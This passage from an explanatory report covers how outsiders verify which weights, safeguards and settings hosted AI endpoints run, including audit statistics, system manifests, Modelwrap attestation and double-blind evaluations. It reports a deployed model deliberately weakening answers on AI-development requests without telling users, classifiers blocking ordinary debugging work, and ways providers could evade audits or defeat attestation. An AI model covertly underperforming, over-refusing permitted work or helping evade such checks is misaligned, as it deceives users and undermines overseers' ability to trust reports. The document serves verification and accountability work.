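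In summer 2024 they applied the character version to 31 endpoints for four Llama models. They made it stricter, to avoid accusing anyone wrongly: an endpoint had to differ from Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, at a 1% error rate, in at least half of ten repetitions. Eleven endpoints did:

| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
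| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra, Together.ai | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Each audit cost less than a dollar. The prompts mattered, as coding tasks and general instructions exposed more differences than Wikipedia snippets did.

The other 20 endpoints may not all have been running Meta's exact weights. Together.ai passed every test, yet it was one of only two providers that disclosed a change likely to affect answers, in its case quantization. If the tested endpoints used it, the test missed it. (Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Together.ai. The paper states that the company did not see the results before publication.)

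The reasons for the eleven failures are also uncertain. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. The three Perplexity continuations printed in the paper, all of a sentence about a horror-film book, give the same publisher and year, while the answers from Meta's weights vary. Perplexity could still have been using the right weights, because a server that samples less randomly than the auditor requested could produce this pattern.

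In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the same mathematics test to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, through several providers. The model scored about 93% on several of them but 80% on Microsoft's Azure. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running old serving software, which ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. Microsoft fixed the problem within days. A hash of the weights would have matched throughout, so it makes sense for Tern's record to list the inference code and settings too.

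### Providers who try to avoid detection

Gao and colleagues assumed that providers do not try to fool the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines what a dishonest provider could do.

Quantizing the model may be enough to avoid detection. The researchers trained classifiers to tell the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7% in every case, where guessing would give 50%. Earlier work had reached about 98% when the answers came from entirely different models. The equality test, applied to quantized versions of smaller models, did little better than the classifiers, with a power below 20%. The median power of 77.4% was much higher, but it included easier cases such as 4-bit weights. The low power is consistent with the 7% that Gao and colleagues found for 8-bit weights when they compared characters.

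Asking the model what it is does not help much. Models can usually name their family and developer but not state their size or precision, and the provider can add a system prompt that tells the model to give another identity.

A provider can also send only some requests to the cheaper model. In tests with 70-billion-parameter Llama models, when 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version, the equality test rejected the endpoint about as often as it would reject an honest one. This is because D shrinks to about q² of its full value when a share q of the answers comes from the substitute, and 0.2² is 4%. To compensate, the auditor would need roughly 1/q² times as many answers, or 25 times as many here. At the prices Gao and colleagues paid, that would still cost less than $25, so random substitution is a serious problem mainly for auditors who stop at a few hundred answers.

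Spending more on an audit does not help if the provider recognizes it. The provider could keep a list of well-known test questions, send those to the genuine model, and send everything else to the substitute. Auditors should therefore write new prompts and mix them with normal traffic.

Some providers also return log probabilities, the model's scores for the tokens it considered. These contain much more information than the text, and Cai and colleagues found that they allow stronger checks. But in March 2025 Anthropic and Amazon did not return them, and other providers returned only a few. Providers can also remove the feature. Several removed a related one after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full list of scores.

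### Testing an endpoint without a reference copy

If the weights are secret, an outsider has nothing to compare the endpoint with on the day of its release, but can check later whether it has changed. Gao and colleagues suggest saving a sample of the endpoint's answers and using it as the reference in a future test.

Tern's record almost provides such a sample. Its transcripts root fixes 1,000 answers from the safety test, but only one per request, and the comparison needs several answers to the same prompt to measure how much Tern's answers normally vary. The developer could add ten answers to each of 25 harmless prompts and publish them with their hash. An outsider who later got clearly different answers from the endpoint would know that something had changed since the report. A dishonest developer could keep the old model running just to answer those public prompts, so it would be safer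 for independent auditors to collect their own samples on the first day and keep their prompts secret.

This method would have shown that "chat-latest" had changed, but not whether the cause was new weights, a new system prompt or a different randomness setting. It also would not have shown whether the first sample came from the model in the safety report, because the developer might have switched models before anyone collected that sample.

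A change can also be too narrow for the test to detect. If someone trained Tern to answer dangerous requests only when they contained a secret phrase, its continuations of Wikipedia articles might look normal. Conversely, an endpoint can fail the test because its answers have become longer, even though its refusal rate is still 97%. Someone who wants to know the refusal rate has to measure it again.

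### The versioning problem

Michaelov and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "versioning problem". Anyone who uses past answers to predict what a model will do assumes that the model under that name is still the same. With hosted models, that assumption can fail for several reasons:

- The provider may replace the model, and a new version may behave very differently even after a small change in training.
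- The provider may update other parts of the service, such as filters, or adapt answers to each user's history.
- Precision, hardware and software affect the answers, and providers rarely disclose them.
- The provider may retire the model, after which nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

They conclude that results for a closed model apply reliably only to the particular runs in the study. Later updates do not make a claim about a single event false, such as a researcher's finding that a hosted model once explained how to make a nerve agent. But updates can make a refusal rate misleading, because readers use it to predict future answers.

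The paper asks providers to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and give users grounds to trust that both promises hold. Its authors know of no provider that does all three. Dated snapshots partly meet the first request, but the Gemini redirect shows that users still rely on the provider to keep a dated name pointing to the same model. A published weights root would make the promise more specific, though outsiders would still need evidence that the endpoint uses those weights.

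Researchers who have to use a closed model can report its name and the date of the test, but this only helps readers see when they should not expect the same behaviour. Researchers using open weights can do much better by recording where and when they downloaded the files, keeping a copy if the licence allows it, and publishing their code and hardware details. A hash would identify the files more reliably than the download date, because a developer can replace downloadable files too.

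Providers have good reasons not to freeze every model. Updates fix bugs, make models faster and can close security holes. Old models also take up chips that could run newer ones. In November 2025, Anthropic said it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in line with their number.

Many snapshots do not last long. *Deprecation notice* lists July 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for "gpt-audio-mini-2025-10-06", less than ten months after the date in its name. "gpt-4-0613", the June 2023 version from the study of prime numbers, was due to shut down on October 23, 2026. The March version it was compared with was already gone, so outsiders can no longer rerun the comparison.

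Storing a retired model is much cheaper than serving it, since the weights only need disk space. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. If a developer keeps the weights and has published each version's weights root, an auditor with access to the stored files could check them against the safety report years later and rerun the test.

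## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: the same weights with different safeguards

Even when an endpoint runs the weights described in a safety report, users may not get the system the developer tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes the two as configurations of one model with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organizations Anthropic has vetted. If Anthropic published a weights root for each product, the roots would match, so a reader could not use them to tell which product a test result describes.

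The two products perform very differently on cybersecurity tasks. Fable 5.1 has a probe, a small detector that reads the numbers inside the model as it runs, which screens all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged traffic, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, these classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. With the safeguards off, the same weights produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on Firefox 147's JavaScript engine.

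The gap can also be small. In R&D World's (2026) comparison of the first generation, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both scored 85.0 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use. Fable 5 scored lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work (84.3 versus 88.0), because a classifier sometimes fired partway through a task and Opus 4.8 took over.

### Weaker answers without notice

Anthropic released that first generation on June 9, 2026, with a safeguard hidden from users. If someone asked for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which named three possible methods: changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction),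 and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA adapters. All three can be used without changing the hash of the stored base weights.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It had disclosed the policy in one paragraph of a 319-page document, but users had no way to know which requests were affected.

AI researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits "appalling". Jeremy Howard of Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging other people's. Anthropic had argued that the limits kept it from helping the developers most willing to break its terms of service. By June 10 it had apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and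 promised to make the safeguard visible. The next day it replaced the passage in the system card with one saying that an Opus model answers such requests and the user gets a notice.

For an evaluator, a hidden limit makes a low score impossible to interpret, since either the model or the safeguard could be responsible. The visible safeguards were already hard enough to deal with. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how four organizations handled them:

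| Evaluator | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index | Counted those answers towards Fable 5's score |
| Vals AI | Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions | Published one score with Opus 4.8's answers and one with refusals as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam | Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks | Reported tasks with and without Opus 4.8 separately, plus a combined score |
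| ARC Prize Foundation | Anthropic would keep the secret test questions for 30 days | Declined to run its verified tests |

The scoring rule could affect a result more than the choice of model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when it included Opus 4.8's answers, which put Fable 5 in second place. When refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Correct answers from Opus 4.8 made up the 37.6-point difference, so the older model supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score.

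### A debugging score of 25.9

On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the controls ended on July 1. Fable 5 returned the same day.

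Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic warned that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Fable 5's debugging score on a benchmark called BridgeBench then fell from 86.2 to 25.9, and people online called the model "caged". The figures come from Jose Antonio Lanz's July 3 report on the news site Decrypt, as summarized in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026). Only three of the 12 tasks had reached Fable 5. The classifier sent the other nine to a different model, and BridgeBench scored each of those tasks as zero.

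If all twelve tasks counted equally, nine zeros would limit the score to 25, so BridgeBench must weight some tasks more heavily or award points in some other way. Still, with equal weights, three tasks at the June average of 86.2 and nine zeros would give only 21.6, so a score of 25.9 is no sign that Fable 5 itself had become worse at debugging.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* shows more clearly what users lost. Fable 5 scored 54.8% on the company's software engineering benchmark, about 10 points lower than in June. Nearly all of the loss was in diagnosing faults from the logs and measurements of running software, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On a benchmark of professional-services work, its score barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

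Honestly reported hashes could have settled the argument over whether Anthropic had replaced the model. If the weights root had stayed the same from June to July while the classifier's hash changed, users would have known to look at the classifier. The hash of the test set matters too. Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* describes an earlier dispute in which BridgeBench reported that the model's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. A critic found that the first run had six tasks and the second had 30, and that scores on the shared tasks had barely changed.

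### Which configuration did the developer test?

A system card usually combines results from several configurations. These examples come from the September card and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, first published in June:

| Test | Configuration |
|---|---|
| Hacking ability, September | Mythos 5.1 through the API, with safeguards off |
| Main audit of misaligned behaviour, September | Mythos 5.1 without the surrounding classifiers |
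| Smaller audit of the full system, September | Fable 5.1 with all classifiers and fallback to other models; Mythos 5.1 with all except the cyber classifiers and no fallback |
| Influence campaigns, compared with a risk threshold, September | A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 |
| Expert trials on biological weapons, June | An earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5 |

A helpful-only version lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Evaluators use it to find out what a model could do if someone got past its refusals. Its weights differ from those of the released model, so readers could tell from a weights root that evaluators had tested a different version. In June Anthropic acknowledged that it had not directly compared the helpful-only version with the final Mythos 5, although it expected their dangerous capabilities to be similar.

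The weights root cannot distinguish the first three rows, because they all concern the same weights. The product name is not precise enough either. The September card describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none, while in the audit it ran with every classifier except the cyber ones. Anthropic relaxes the biology safeguards through one program and plans to relax the cyber safeguards through another, so two vetted customers could both have "Mythos 5.1" with different safeguards.

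Model names can also be wrong. Two days after publishing the June card, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on the figures for three tests. A Merkle root of the weights printed on those figures would have been the same for both models, so only a hash that covered the safeguards could have been used to detect the mistake.

Shared weights are also weak evidence that two products are equally safe. In its launch post, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because they are the same model. That was a fair approximation, but the later audit of the full Fable 5.1 system found slightly worse results on several measures, because the models that took over after a misuse safeguard blocked a request were less aligned.

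OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol raises a similar question about timing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reproduces the card's main points, says that OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) had declined. Refusal rates measured before and after the adjustment would describe different systems. The weights root would show the adjustment only if OpenAI had made it by further training.

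### A manifest for the whole system

Tern's record has a single entry for safeguard settings, which is too coarse for a product like Fable. A system manifest would list every part that shapes an answer, with its hash. Suppose Tern's developer also offers a general and a trusted version:

```
                       general access   trusted access
weights root           a41f09c2         a41f09c2
tokenizer              5be7d310         5be7d310
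configuration          c09a6e4f         c09a6e4f
inference code         17d2b8a5         17d2b8a5
adapters               none             none
steering vectors       none             none
system prompt          e83c5170         e83c5170   salted
classifier weights     7d20c6b1         7d20c6b1
classifier thresholds  2be95f08         c4138ad6   salted
routing rules          91fa3c7e         05d7be42   salted
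fallback manifest      d86b1e93         none
tools                  4c7e02a9         4c7e02a9
sampling settings      9c62d7a4         9c62d7a4
reasoning effort       high             high

manifest hash          b3905ec7         68ad14f2
```

The weights roots match and the manifest hashes do not. A safety claim that cites b3905ec7 is about the general version only.

The system prompt needs an entry because developers use it to compensate for problems in the weights. In June Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. It largely fixed this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat website. A company that uses the model through the API writes its own system prompt and does not automatically get that fix.

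A fallback model needs a complete manifest of its own. In the June card, Anthropic promised a fallback to "the most recent Claude Opus model", so a new Opus release could change the answers Fable users get even if Fable itself did not change. There can also be more than one fallback. In the audit of Fable 5.1, blocked cyber requests went to Opus 4.8, and blocked requests about biology and AI research went to Opus 5.

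The routing rules depend on where people use the model. When a classifier fired on Fable 5, Anthropic's apps switched to Opus automatically and notified the user, but the API returned a refusal unless the developer had set up a fallback. With the same weights and classifiers, a prompt could therefore get an answer in the app but a refusal through the API, which a benchmark could score as zero. The model's developer should publish separate manifests for the apps and the API.

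A model with web search can find answers that its weights do not contain. The participants in Anthropic's biological weapons trials generally had web search and research tools, so those results do not measure what the model can do alone.

Outsiders may not be able to choose the sampling settings. *Claude Fable 5* (3h4x, 2026) notes that the API does not accept the usual settings for randomness and returns an error if a developer explicitly turns off the model's reasoning. Only Anthropic can record the values it uses. Reasoning effort is also easy to get wrong. One of the June corrections changed the effort level reported for Fable 5's best Vending-Bench result from "max" to "high".

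A manifest lists the routes a request can take but doesn't record which one each request took, so the transcripts should name the model that produced each answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded switches to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, which evaluators had to search to find out which model they were scoring. If the transcripts had included this information, anyone reading them could have seen that Fable 5 attempted only three of the 12 BridgeBench tasks.

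### Secret safeguards that change quickly

Developers have good reasons not to publish their safeguards. An attacker with a copy of a classifier could test millions of prompts against it in private and use only those that got through. Addy Osmani, a software engineer, accepts that Anthropic cannot publish how some safeguards work, but asks for a simple signal when the system has handled a request differently.

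Publishing a salted hash reveals much less than publishing the safeguard, but it would still show when the developer changed something. If a jailbreak became public on Monday and every safeguard hash was unchanged on Tuesday, attackers would know that the developer had probably not fixed it. They can usually learn the same thing by trying the jailbreak, so they would gain little from the hashes.

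Revealing when settings change is riskier for safeguards that attackers cannot easily probe, such as systems that look for patterns of misuse after the fact. The developer could add a new salt to the entries for these safeguards every day, so that their hashes changed even if the settings did not. An auditor given the salts and settings could still check which days had real changes, but the public could not.

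The other objection is that logging would delay urgent fixes, but it doesn't have to. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and logging should not hold them up. The developer can switch on the fix first and log the new manifest afterwards, and hashing a classifier of a few gigabytes takes only seconds.

Repeating the safety tests takes far longer, so the new manifest should list the claims the developer has not yet retested. Those claims should keep pointing to the old manifest until the developer retests them. In July, the 99% block rate would have pointed to the new manifest and the June benchmark scores to the old one. Outside testers could cite the same hashes. Anthropic reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found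 them extraordinarily strong. If each result included a manifest hash, a reader could check whether that finding covers the safeguards in use today or a version Anthropic has since replaced.

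## Modelwrap: a server that can load only the committed weights

A manifest hash in a safety report identifies the system the developer tested, but outsiders still have to trust the developer to run that system on its servers. Secure hardware can replace part of that trust. In February, Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts AI models, described Modelwrap, an open-source tool that ties a running server to the Merkle root of the weights it loads.

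### What the chip signs

Tinfoil runs its models in secure enclaves, hardware-protected areas whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Each of its enclaves holds a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. Tinfoil's *What is Confidential Computing?* explains how recent AMD and Intel processors create such enclaves. A small security processor inside the chip generates an encryption key for each enclave. The memory controller encrypts everything the enclave writes to memory and decrypts what it reads back, and the processor blocks the host's software from reaching that memory.

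An operator could say it was using an enclave when it was not, so the chip also provides an attestation. As the virtual machine starts, the chip hashes the software that starts it. The result is called a measurement, and the chip signs it. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the signed report as

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}(H(\text{code}), \text{nonce})$$

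Here sk is a secret key that the hardware protects. The person checking the report chooses a new random number, the nonce, for each check, so the operator cannot pass off an old report as a new one. On AMD's chips, the security processor signs the report with a key unique to that chip, and AMD's certificates show that the key belongs to genuine AMD hardware. On Intel's chips, a special enclave signs the report with a key that Intel certifies.

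The measurement covers the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the kernel's command line, which holds its start-up settings. The server loads the weights from disk later, so the measurement doesn't depend on them. An operator could therefore start the software it had promised, obtain a valid report, and then have the server load a 4-bit copy of Tern.

Modelwrap closes this gap by measuring both the root hash of the correct weights and the code that checks the weights against that hash as part of start-up.

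### From a commit to a measured root hash

Preparing a public model takes five steps:

1. The operator names a Hugging Face repository and one commit hash.
2. Modelwrap downloads the files, compares them with Hugging Face's checksums and arranges them in a standard folder layout.
3. It packs the folder into a read-only disk image.
4. It cuts the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes and builds a Merkle tree over them with SHA-256.
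5. The operator writes the root hash into a configuration file and puts the hash of that file on the kernel's command line.

Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes the last step, which links the weights to the chip's signature:

```
signed attestation report
  measurement
    firmware
    kernel
    kernel command line
      hash of configuration file
        root hash of disk image
          every 4 KB block of the weights
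```

Any change to the weights therefore changes the measurement.

Outsiders can check the root only if they can build exactly the same image. Modelwrap therefore does the packing with fixed versions of its tools, and each version of the file layout has a number. Tinfoil's *Model weights* gives an example entry for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google:

```
repository    google/gemma-4-31B-it
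commit        419b2efe...
root hash     0900ca6b...
data size     62,578,683,904 bytes
```

The entry's size also matches the full 16-bit version of the model, whose 31 billion weights need about 62 GB at two bytes each. An 8-bit version would need about half that.

The root also depends on the model's name. According to the tool's documentation, Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026), the tool computes a salt from the repository name and commit and mixes it into the tree. The salt is public and hides nothing, but it gives different roots to two repositories with identical weights, and to two commits that differ only by a typo fix in the model card. Tern's weights root, a41f09c2, would not match its Modelwrap root either, because the trees have different shapes. Tern's record would need an extra line for the Modelwrap root, and someone with the files would have to confirm that both roots describe the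 same weights.

### A check on every read

Modelwrap leaves the checking to dm-verity, the part of Linux that compares disk blocks with a hash tree. Android phones have used it since 2013 to detect changes to their system files.

When the serving program vLLM requests part of the weights, the kernel fetches the block, hashes it and follows the tree up to the root. vLLM gets the block only if the hashes match, and otherwise gets a read error. Since this happens inside the operating system, Tinfoil can use vLLM without modifying it.

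An OMS signature check happens once, before loading. An operator who controls the disk could present the right files for that check, then swap them before the server reads them. dm-verity prevents this by checking the data as the server reads it.

Suppose Tinfoil hosted Tern and wanted to save money by secretly using the 4-bit copy. If it replaced only the disk image, the server would fail to load the model. If it also put the new root in the configuration file, the model would load, but the measurement would change and the check described below would fail. To pass that check, Tinfoil would have to publish a release with the new root and enter it in a public log. The name "Tern" could then refer to different weights, but anyone could find out that the weights had changed, and when.

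This is much stronger evidence than an outsider can get from the model's answers. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the answers rarely showed that a model was an 8-bit copy, whereas such a copy would always have a different root on disk.

### The client's check

Users connect through Tinfoil's client software, which runs on their own computers and is also open source. Before it sends a prompt, it does the following:

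1. It fetches the attestation report and checks the signature against the chip maker's root certificate, which is built into the client.
2. It fetches the measurement that the published release should have, and checks that this measurement is in Sigstore's transparency log.
3. It compares the two measurements.
4. It checks that the encryption key for the connection is the one in the attestation report.

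The client stops if any check fails. Without the fourth check, the operator could run one enclave that passes the others, forward its report to everyone, and answer their prompts from another machine. To prevent this, the enclave generates its own key pair when it starts, puts the public key in the report, and never releases the private key.

Because of the second check, users don't have to rebuild the software. GitHub's servers build each release, compute its expected measurement and send it to the log. Auditors can repeat the build and should get the same bytes.

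For Tinfoil's public service, however, the client checks only a router, which runs in its own enclave, and the router checks the enclave that holds the model. The router's measured code fixes which repository to trust for each model, but it accepts the latest release from that repository. A user who runs the client today and again next month may therefore get different weights, even though every check passes both times.

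Tinfoil is testing a feature that lets a client require a particular release. On the public service, this would apply to the router, since that is the enclave the client checks. The router would still look up the latest release of the model. To identify the weights in use, a user can request the router's list of verified models, which gives each model's release and expected measurement, and then find the root hash in that release's configuration file. Someone comparing the service with a safety report needs to take these steps because a successful connection shows only that the model matches Tinfoil's latest release.

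### Loading time and storage

Tinfoil measured the cost of its own system. Preparing an image is a one-time job:

| Model | Size | Time to build the image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 minutes 5 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 minutes 25 seconds |

At the speeds of the two larger models, Tern's 140 GB would take a little over three minutes.

The hash tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the image. With 128 hashes in each node, the lowest level of the tree is 1/128 the size of the data, the next level is 1/128 the size of that, and so on:

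$$\frac{1}{128} + \frac{1}{128^2} + \dots = \frac{1}{127} \approx 0.8\%$$

Tinfoil reports that the checks make loading a model from a fast disk take about 80% longer when none of the files are already in memory. It expects a newer version of Linux to make these reads roughly 35% faster.

A server usually loads its model once and then runs for a long time. Tinfoil reports no slowdown in answering prompts, because dm-verity has nothing left to check once the weights are in GPU memory. These figures cover only the block checks, not any slowdown from running the model in an enclave.

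### Public and private weights

If the weights are public, anyone can download the same commit, run Modelwrap and compare the result with the root in the server's configuration. A match, together with the client's checks, shows that the server reads exactly the files the developer released.

Modelwrap can also pack a private folder. The root still appears in the attestation, and the developer can keep even Tinfoil from reading the image by encrypting it and giving the key only to an enclave that has passed attestation. Outsiders have no files to hash, so if the root is the same on Monday and Friday, they learn that the model has not changed, but not which model it is.

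That is more useful if the developer has already put the root in a safety report. If an attested server then runs with the same root, files with that root must exist, because no server could load weights if the root were a random string. Users also know that the endpoint uses those files. They still do not know that the developer ran the refusal test on the same files, unless that test also ran in an enclave.

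A private image could also contain more than one model. Some models come with their own Python code, and a developer could write code that sends ordinary prompts to one set of weights and suspicious ones to another. The root would be the same whichever set the code used. Before relying on a private root, an auditor should check that the public configuration does not allow the server to run code from the image.

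### What users still have to trust

Users have to trust the chip makers, including NVIDIA when the model runs on its GPUs. Tinfoil's virtual machine checks each GPU's proof that it is in its protected mode and does not start if the proof fails. Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted secret keys from enclaves and forged attestation reports, although such attacks take considerable resources. The operator, whom users are trying to check, has that physical access.

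The doubts about elliptic curves since the NSA's warning of December 2026 also affect attestation. Intel's reports for this kind of enclave use ECDSA P-256 signatures, while AMD's use a 384-bit curve. Attestation depends on keys tied to chips already in data centres, so replacing its signatures would probably take much longer than re-signing a manifest. Cryptographic proofs that an answer came from committed weights don't need trusted hardware, but they require far more computation.

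The measured software can also have bugs. When Azure's servers ignored the reasoning setting for gpt-oss-120b, an attestation would have identified the outdated program but would not have revealed the bug. Somebody has to read the code behind a measurement and decide whether it does what users want.

Software can change the model after dm-verity has verified every block. vLLM, for example, can convert 16-bit weights to 8-bit as it loads them, or add a LoRA adapter to the base weights. The root on disk would still be correct in both cases. Tinfoil's configuration file includes the command that starts vLLM and the hash of the container image (the packaged program), so a careful reader could spot either change, but someone who compared only the root would miss it. A safety report should therefore cite the hash of the whole configuration as well as the weights root, much like the system manifest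 for Tern.

The chip also does not take a new measurement while the server runs. If an attacker used a bug in vLLM to alter the weights in GPU memory, the server would keep presenting the same valid report.

Tinfoil warns that an operator could return to a vulnerable earlier version. Ordinary start-up measurements do not prevent this, because an old release may have a valid measurement too. Tinfoil's new client, still in beta, also requires confirmation that the release is current, and by default that confirmation must be no more than seven days old.

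### Apple's and Google's attested services

Apple and Google use attestation mainly to protect users' data. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone, and its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in 2026 that the service would also run on Google's servers. Apple promises to publish every binary (compiled program) for inspection, and its devices accept only software Apple has approved. For components that could leak user data, the attestation relies on at least two independent hardware vendors, so one vendor's compromised key is not enough to fake it. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google machines it uses, which makes it harder to slip in a tampered one, whereas Tinfoil has no comparable list.

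Outsiders could verify less of Google's service when it launched. According to *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google publishes hashes of the application binaries, but its servers check each other's attestations against internal reference values. An outside auditor reviewed the design, and Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence later.

The hash of a binary identifies the program that handles a user's data. It identifies the model's weights only if the binary contains them or the program checks their hash, as Tinfoil's does. Otherwise, a company could replace the model and the program would still pass attestation.

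### The Weight Custody Manifest

Modelwrap lets users check an operator, while the Weight Custody Manifest lets a developer check customers who run the developer's secret model on their own machines. The company OPAQUE released the manifest as an open specification in September 2026. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the weights stay encrypted until the machine proves that it meets the developer's conditions.

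The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved serving software. The customer's server requests a single-use challenge from a key broker and returns an attestation that includes the challenge, a measurement of the server's software and a fresh public key. If everything matches the manifest, the broker encrypts the key to the weights so that only that server can read it. The server must renew its permission regularly. If it fails to, it must stop serving the model and erase the key.

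This could help stop customers from running a downloaded model without the safeguards the developer tested, which ordinary signatures don't prevent. Tern's developer could approve only serving software that includes its filters, and a customer who removed them would not get the key. The approval would be only as good as the developer's review of that software. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, points out that an approved program with a function for exporting the weights can still export them.

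The public demonstration tests only the decision rule. Siddique gave the broker one approved measurement and one altered measurement, and the broker released the key for the first and refused it for the second. But the broker and the server were parts of one ordinary Python program, which used synthetic attestations and a placeholder key and involved no enclave or model. The 91 tests that come with the specification also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks for GPUs. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Anyone who wants to rely on the manifest would have to repeat that test on the machines they plan to use.

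## Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: a safety evaluation inside secure hardware

Developers can use enclaves for safety tests as well as for serving users. Google tried this in summer 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive model from the year before. Outside evaluators tested the model in a setup that was meant to hide their prompts from Google and the model's weights from them.

Five organizations took part. Google supplied the model and the cloud servers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit auditor, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each ran an evaluation. MLCommons, an industry body that maintains AI benchmarks, provided AVERI's prompts. OpenMined, another nonprofit, provided PySyft, the software that coordinated the two sides. The partners call the method a double-blind evaluation.

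### Two secrets in one machine

An evaluator who tests a hosted model through its endpoint sends every prompt to the developer in readable form. Even if the developer promises not to keep the prompts, some may end up in later training data, and a model may then score well because it memorized them. The developer could instead give the evaluator the weights, but developers almost never do this. In *Double Blind Evals*, the pilot's technical report, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

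An ordinary enclave protects one customer from the company that owns the machine, but a double-blind evaluation also has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires can agree on a short open-source program that takes both balances and outputs only the name of the richer person. Each uses attestation to check that the enclave is running that program before sending in their own balance.

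Unlike the millionaires, who can both read the whole program, each side in an evaluation may have code it wants to hide, because inference code can reveal how a model works and scoring code can reveal what a test looks for. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side hide parts of its code. The hidden parts may call only functions on an agreed list, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers, and none of those functions can send data over a network. A program called syft-restrict checks this when someone submits code. The evaluator can then approve code it can't read and not worry that the code will send the prompts to the developer.

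### From a mock interface to a result

The full procedure has six steps:

1. The developer publishes a mock interface, a fake model that accepts the same inputs as the real one. The evaluator uses it to write and debug the test code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
3. Each side requests an attestation report and checks that the enclave is running the expected software.
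4. The developer uploads the weights and inference code, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and test code. Both use encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from the blacked-out parts. Nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand. It then shuts down.

In the general design, the enclave releases only aggregate figures. In the pilot, AVERI decrypted the model's answers itself and its staff graded them.

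### What the partners tested

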